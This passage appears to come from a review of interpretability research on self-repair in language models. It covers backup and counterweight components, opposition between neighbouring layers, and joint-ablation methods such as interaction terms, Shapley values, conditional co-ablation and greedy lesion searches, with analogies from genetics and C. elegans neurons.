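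The study tested 81 later components, most of them neurons or other small parts whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". The gain was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The models showed the same response before their developers trained them to follow instructions, so it does not come from that training.

### Seven heads in GPT-2 small

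The experimenters ran the same test on GPT-2 small, using heads that earlier researchers had identified. They varied the signal in two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and measured the ten heads of the known circuit in the last two layers. Seven followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had the strongest gain, at −0.886, and the next strongest was −0.127.

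Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, L11H10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled L10H7. L11H10 therefore seems to have received much of the signal through L10H7.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that backup in this circuit is the release of a connection that was already active. This fits L10H7 well, but five of the seven heads are backup name movers, and for them a negative gain could also mean that they contribute nothing until the signal is reduced. For example, a head with an own value of 0.1 and a gain of −0.1 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.1 when the signal is neutral, so it does take over some of the missing work. The straight line suggests that it does so gradually instead of switching on at a threshold, but it doesn't show that the head was working against the answer beforehand.

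### One explanation or several

The evidence for the straight line is weaker than it appears from the counts. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at ½ and −½. In the four larger models, the typical error was 9 per cent of the component's range. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so almost any smooth curve would have predicted the results well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments reduced the squared error, weighted by the precision of each measurement, to about a quarter of the single line's. Beyond −1, the response levelled off and the line no longer fitted.

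The 81 components were not a random sample, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the rest of the network. All the main experiments used one task and one answer position, and the GPT-2 test covered only ten heads. Without the measurements at the normal dose, two of those heads no longer met the criterion, and an earlier head, which the signal can't reach, began to meet it.

The dose account could still explain much of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. A replacement from unrelated text gives a different dose on every token, so even components with fixed gains would appear to respond erratically. Nobody has tested this by calculating the doses in their experiment. That would be hard on ordinary text, because most tokens have no obvious opposite to define a dose of −1.

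The two studies also give very different figures for normalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that it explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response the researchers checked. This doesn't refute the earlier estimate of around 30 per cent, which measured a share of the head's contribution on different text. The interventions also differed. Replacing a head's output with an unrelated one usually shortens the stream, but giving a neuron its value from a closely matched statement doesn't necessarily shorten it.

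The dose equation describes how a component responds but doesn't explain why it has that gain. Copy suppression in L10H7 and a neuron that lowers the score of "true" may follow the same equation for different reasons. The evidence so far suggests that much of self-repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model, and that normalisation and real backup also contribute.

### Layers that oppose the previous layer

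If opposition between components is part of normal processing, it should be visible without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* by measuring the cosine similarity between what different layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. A negative value means that one layer partly reverses what the other added.

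In five of the seven model families tested, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers wrote in partly opposing directions, with an average similarity of about −0.2 and lows of −0.4. Two independent random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. The opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and came mainly from the MLP blocks.

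The researchers multiplied the first layer's contribution by amounts from 0 to 2 to test whether the second layer was responding to it. The second layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the multiplier. When they removed the contribution completely, the second layer often wrote partly in the direction of what was missing. This effect was strongest in the earlier layers. The test measured only the direction of the response, so it doesn't show how much of the model's prediction recovered.

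The correction was selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the second layer would respond to a small change along each direction of its input. For many of the directions that the first layer had used most, the second layer either removed about as much as the first had added or added about half as much again. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that one layer adds several possible interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones.

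These results support the dose account because the opposition exists in intact models and changes almost linearly with the signal. But this opposition can't be the source of all self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers first found backup heads.

### Recovery from a damaged input

A model can also recover from errors in its input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small transformers without MLP blocks to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only correct sequences. They then tested the models on new sequences with some of the numbers replaced. The larger model, with ten layers, still got half the answers right when 40 per cent of the numbers were wrong.

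To trace the recovery through the model, researchers ran it on a damaged sequence and restored the normal activations at one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect on the answer as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers nearly all the effect came from restoring the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same general shift.

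Garg and Beck also removed four, six or all eight heads from one layer of the small model. Accuracy averaged across the layers stayed close to normal, so recovery usually didn't depend on a particular group of heads, although the average could hide one crucial layer.

This robustness differs from self-repair after an ablation because the remaining correct numbers in a damaged sequence still reveal the rule, so the model can succeed without any component replacing another. The experiment still shows that a network can tolerate damage that was absent from its training. Further training on damaged sequences made the ten-layer model even more tolerant. After training with half the numbers damaged, it could get half the answers right with up to 90 per cent of the numbers wrong, and its accuracy on normal sequences hardly changed.

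### Why training might produce self-repair

A trained model normally never loses a head while running, so spare heads seem like a waste of parameters. Dropout was the first explanation for them, but self-repair also developed in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout. Dropout could still strengthen self-repair. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without it, but none of these studies did. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may also prevent neighbouring layers from opposing each other, because the two model families without that pattern, GPT-2 and Phi, both use dropout. This is only a correlation, since the families differ in other ways.

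McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that still work without it. They call this "natural dropout".

Another explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that a layer may correct errors that remain in the residual stream it receives. If an earlier head has already copied the name into the stream, a later head does not copy it again. Removing the earlier head leaves the name out of the stream, so the later head copies it instead.

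Some evidence suggests that a head contributes less when its job already seems to be done. Backup name movers began to copy names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. In GPT-2 medium, adding a head's own output to its input made that head contribute less. On more varied text, some of the backup heads copy names even in the intact model.

Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis as a general account. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that self-repair does not occur for induction heads or for the previous-token heads that feed into them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that removing one previous-token head in GPT-2 small mattered much more once other heads were gone, which suggests that self-repair does occur for that head. That study measured copying as a whole, not the head's direct effect, so the two observations may be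 compatible.

The model has to learn the opposition between neighbouring layers. The architecture may make such corrections possible, but residual connections alone don't produce them. In published checkpoints of OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition 5 per cent of the way through pretraining. It had appeared by 21 per cent and then became stronger. Self-repair through normalisation, by contrast, needs no learned response to damage, because it follows directly from the formula for rescaling the stream.

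A third explanation is that some components oppose others to keep the model from becoming too confident. Wang and colleagues suggested this for the negative name movers. Suppose there are two possible words and the one the model ranks first is right 90 per cent of the time. The model's average loss is 0.47 nats if it gives that word a probability of 99 per cent, but only 0.33 if it gives it 90 per cent. Training would therefore favour a component that lowers the score of an overconfident prediction. This component should act as a counterweight, subtracting more when the signal is strong, so that it doesn't also weaken uncertain predictions.

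This would explain why a network contains counterweights even though nobody ablates it during normal use. But none of these experiments tested whether the counterweights improve calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One could test this directly by holding the counterweights at fixed values on ordinary text and checking whether the model becomes overconfident.

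## Removing components in groups

When removing a component changes nothing, removing it together with others can show whether it is a spare or unused. Removing a spare component has an effect once the components it can replace are gone, while removing an unused one still changes nothing.

### The interaction of two components

The interaction of two components *a* and *b* is the loss from removing both minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone:

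*I*(*a*, *b*) = Δ({*a*, *b*}) − Δ(*a*) − Δ(*b*).

Removing both is the same as removing *b* and then *a*, so the interaction also equals Δ(*a* | {*b*}) − Δ(*a*). This is how much the effect of removing *a* grows once *b* is gone. For the two units that carried the same cat signal, the interaction is 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 0.5. An unused component has an interaction of zero with every other component.

Interactions can also be negative. If a task needs two components that work in sequence, removing either one loses all 100 points, and so does removing both. The interaction is 100 − 100 − 100 = −100.

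A positive interaction doesn't prove that one component takes over from another, because the choice of score can produce the interaction by itself. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits, and removing either *a* or *b* lowers that lead by 2, whether or not the other is present. Removing one leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both brings the lead to −1, so the answer is wrong. The interaction is 100 percentage points in accuracy but zero in logit difference.

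### Pairs of genes and pairs of neurons

In the extreme case, which geneticists call synthetic lethality, a cell survives the loss of either of two genes but dies if it loses both. A drug that blocks one gene in such a pair may kill tumour cells that have already lost the other. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) points out that most studies had disturbed one element at a time and often found little effect. In genetics, duplicate genes or alternative pathways may explain the lack of effect.

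Towlson and Barabási (2020), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, looked for the same pattern in the worm's neurons. In one example that experimenters had already found, worms can't move backwards after losing two classes of neuron, AVA and AVD, but still can after losing only one. To search systematically, Towlson and Barabási used the control model that had earlier predicted the effects of killing single neurons. It calculates how many muscles the worm can control independently in response to a gentle touch, which is 89 in a healthy worm.

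They removed each of the 38,781 pairs of neurons from the wiring diagram, and 5,428 of these removals lowered the count. Nearly all of the 5,428 pairs contained at least one neuron that was already essential by itself in the model. Apart from the trivial case of removing both neurons that sense a touch to the rear, only 57 consisted of two individually dispensable neurons. These 57 pairs involved only 16 different neurons and made up about 1 in 590 of all pairs of individually dispensable neurons.

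One of these pairs is VA09 and VA10. Two muscles near the tail receive input from only four neurons, including these two, and the four probably carry only three independent signals. Removing either VA09 or VA10 leaves at least two signals, which is enough to control the two muscles separately. Removing both probably leaves one, so the worm loses that separate control.

The comparison with synthetic lethality has limits. A cell missing both genes dies, while the model predicts that a worm missing both neurons loses independent control of one muscle out of 89. Towlson and Barabási also predicted the 57 pairs from the wiring diagram and did not test them in living worms. A pair could be dispensable in this model but necessary for something other than the response to touch.

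### Too many groups to test

Removing units in pairs can miss redundancy among three or more. If three units carry the same signal and any one of them is sufficient, removing any two has no effect, and all the pairwise interactions are zero. The function is lost only when all three are removed. Towlson and Barabási therefore also tested triplets, of which there are 3,580,779, and found 46 that reduced control.

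The number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to test them all. Each component can be present or absent, so *n* components have 2ⁿ combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triplets of these heads, but testing all of the about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years at a billion per second.

### Shapley values

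One way to summarise all these combinations is the Shapley value. Start with every component removed, put them back one at a time in some order, and record how much the score rises when *c* returns. The Shapley value of *c* is the average of this rise over all possible orders:

φ(*c*) = average of [*v*(*P* and *c*) − *v*(*P*)],

where *P* is the set of components that came back before *c*, and *v* is the score with only the listed components present.

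Suppose a network scores 100 if C works and at least one of A and B works, and 0 otherwise. Removing A alone costs nothing, removing B alone costs nothing, and removing C costs 100. With three components there are six orders:

| Order of return | Rise from A | Rise from B | Rise from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
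| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

The three values add up to 100, the difference in score between the intact network and one with all components removed. A and B now get some credit, and a fourth component that never affected the score would get zero.

But the average doesn't show how the components depend on each other. A second network would have the same Shapley values as the first if A and B each always added 16.7 points and C always added 66.7. In that network, A and B are not spares for each other, and removing either one lowers the score by 16.7 points. The interaction of A and B distinguishes the two networks, because it is 100 in the first and zero in the second.

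Each component in a large group of spares can also look unimportant. If C needs any one of ten interchangeable components, each has a Shapley value of only 0.9, although the network fails without the group. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to the string section of an orchestra, where the other players can cover for one missing violinist. Each player therefore has a small value, but their values can add up to a large total. The paper also notes that a Shapley value is a single number for the whole performance and doesn't show when a player contributed.

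### A network that plays Space Invaders

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single removals with Shapley values in a network small enough to trace its internal workings. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections and played the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm chose both its wiring and its weights. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human, so it had learned the game only partly.

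One study removed each neuron and each connection individually. Even with only 51 connections, there were about 2 quadrillion combinations, too many to test, so the study estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

The single removals gave contradictory results. The most critical connection ran from neuron 0 back to itself, yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, had almost no effect.

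The wiring explains the contradiction. Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. Input neuron −4 excites it, and a connection from neuron 0 to itself suppresses it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes so active that the network keeps choosing to do nothing, and the score drops. Also removing the connection from neuron −4 prevents this, as does removing neuron 0 entirely. The two connections have a strongly negative interaction, like the two lesions in Sprague's cats. The self-connection is necessary only because it cancels a harmful input that evolution left in place.

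This pair stood out in the Shapley values. The self-connection had the highest value, and the connection from neuron −4, which had seemed unimportant when removed alone, had a clearly negative one. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that removing parts one at a time gives a biased picture of what each contributes.

That conclusion needs a qualification. The Shapley values also ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron, although the single removal had correctly shown that the intact network plays just as well without it. Its high value must come from averaging over networks in which other parts are missing too, and those networks never occur in normal play. Neither ranking would have explained the network's behaviour without the joint removal and the wiring diagram.

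In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou used the same kind of average to find the neurons responsible for a network's behaviour.

### Finding the backups for a removed component

Researchers often have a narrower question, which is what takes over when one particular component is gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, answer it by comparing two states of the network instead of averaging over many. The researcher first chooses a primary set, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small, and then does the following:

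1. Remove each remaining head from the intact model, one at a time, and measure how far the predictions change.
2. Remove the whole primary set.
3. With the primary set still missing, remove each remaining head again and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the first change from the second and rank the heads by the result.

The size of a change is the variance of the shifts in all the words' logits, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gave those words. Computing this doesn't require the right answer. If every logit shifts by the same amount, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the predictions don't change.

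Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be detected in the intact model. Suppose a head's output affects the prediction only when the primary set is inactive. In the intact model, removing the head or slightly changing its activation has no effect, so these tests cannot distinguish it from an unused head. Transplanting an activation into it would also have no effect until the primary set was removed.

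They also show what the second removal adds. If the primary set consists of heads *p* and *q*, the effect of removing a head *u* changes by

*I*(*u*, *p*) + *I*(*u*, *q*) + *I*(*u*, *p*, *q*),

where the last term is the part that appears only when all three are missing. The method measures this sum directly, without testing each combination. However, positive and negative terms can cancel. The ranking also compares only the sizes of the two changes, so a head that shifts the logits one way before the removal and equally far the other way afterwards would score zero.

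On the task of naming a recipient, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight known backup heads as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. The table shows how well different rankings separated the eight backups from other heads. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

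| Basis of the ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth from the first effect to the second | 0.941 |
| How closely the head's activity follows the name movers' in the intact model | 0.93 |

The growth in the effect clearly worked better than either effect alone. It also worked with other replacement values, scoring between 0.961 and 0.974 with means, resampled values and random noise. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and selected the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by their removal. With these as the primary set, the score fell to 0.40. The result therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on the amount of damage.

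The last row of the table shows that a simple correlation in the intact model found these backups almost as well as hundreds of ablations did. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only measurements of one head at a time.

The ranking was also less exact than 0.941 may suggest. Only four of its top eight heads were known backups. Removing those eight along with the name movers gave a logit difference 0.99 away from the result of removing the known backups. The gap was 1.24 for eight random heads and 1.79 for the eight chosen by correlation. The selected heads still mattered for the repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the selected heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

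The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. In 12 further tests, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, the method found better additions to a set of induction heads than random selection did, and in five of them it also beat simply adding the next most typical induction heads.

The method takes little compute. With 141 candidates, it needs 283 ablated runs over the prompts, compared with 567 to measure every interaction between a candidate and an individual name mover. It took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 heads. But it finds only backups for the primary set the researcher supplied, and it can miss backups that compensate for each other. If three heads carry the same signal and the first is the primary set, removing either of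 the other two along with it changes nothing, because the remaining head still carries the signal. The researcher would have to add one of those two to the primary set and repeat the search.

Interactions can also distort tests of a single component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with others whenever its role depends on them. In the network with A, B and C, removing only C lowers the score by 100 points, but restoring C alone after removing all three does not raise it. Both tests change only C, but the results differ because C is useless without A or B.

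### Building a large lesion head by head

If researchers don't know which components belong together, they can build a group greedily, adding one component at a time. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports using this method on 11 language models to find sets of attention heads whose removal made a model tell a story or explain a recipe as a person with aphasia might. A classifier trained on patients' speech scored each answer. The researchers ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one alone, then removed them cumulatively in that order until the classifier gave the target type of aphasia a probability above one half. Finally, they put back any heads whose removal wasn't needed to stay above that threshold.

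The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. In the other 12, the models produced garbled text unlike any patient's speech.

The order of removal influenced which heads ended up in a lesion. In Llama-2-13B-chat, removing any one of 1,305 of the 1,600 heads left the story unchanged word for word, so these heads tied in the ranking. The search removed tied heads in order of layer, starting with the first. One lesion of Llama-2-7B-chat grew to 740 heads, more than 560 of them tied, before pruning reduced it to 276. The position of such a lesion partly reflects the tie-breaking rule rather than what the heads do.

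Ranking heads by their individual effects can also miss groups, because two heads that can fully replace each other both rank low. A different search avoided this by sampling whole sets of heads. In seven of the models, its successful lesions had a median of 8 heads, compared with 33 for the greedy search. But it succeeded in only 23 of 42 cases, while the greedy search succeeded in 38, so the two medians cover different cases. Pruning guarantees at most that no single head can be restored without losing the effect, so a much smaller set might still work.

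Most heads in a finished lesion seemed necessary to its effect. In a typical lesion, restoring any one of 83 per cent of the heads while the model read the prompt undid the effect. But 80 per cent of the resulting answers were still garbled, and only 13 per cent resembled healthy speech. Removing these heads together was necessary to produce one particular kind of broken answer, which is much weaker evidence that they share a function in normal language.

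Removing a large enough group of components will impair almost any ability. One lesion in Pythia-6.9B removed 578 of the model's 1,024 heads. On 15 short tests of comprehension and repetition, the models' median score fell from 8.5 to 4 after lesioning. The search for lesions had aimed to produce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, but these types reappeared in only 1 of the lesioned models' 184 answers to new prompts. The lesions had impaired language in general, and the particular type of aphasia mostly appeared only in the answer used to find each lesion.

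The same caution applies to groups that researchers choose for better reasons. For example, removing the community of induction heads also ruined GPT-2 large's performance on ordinary text. Joint ablations therefore need a matched control and a second task at least as much as single-component ablations do.
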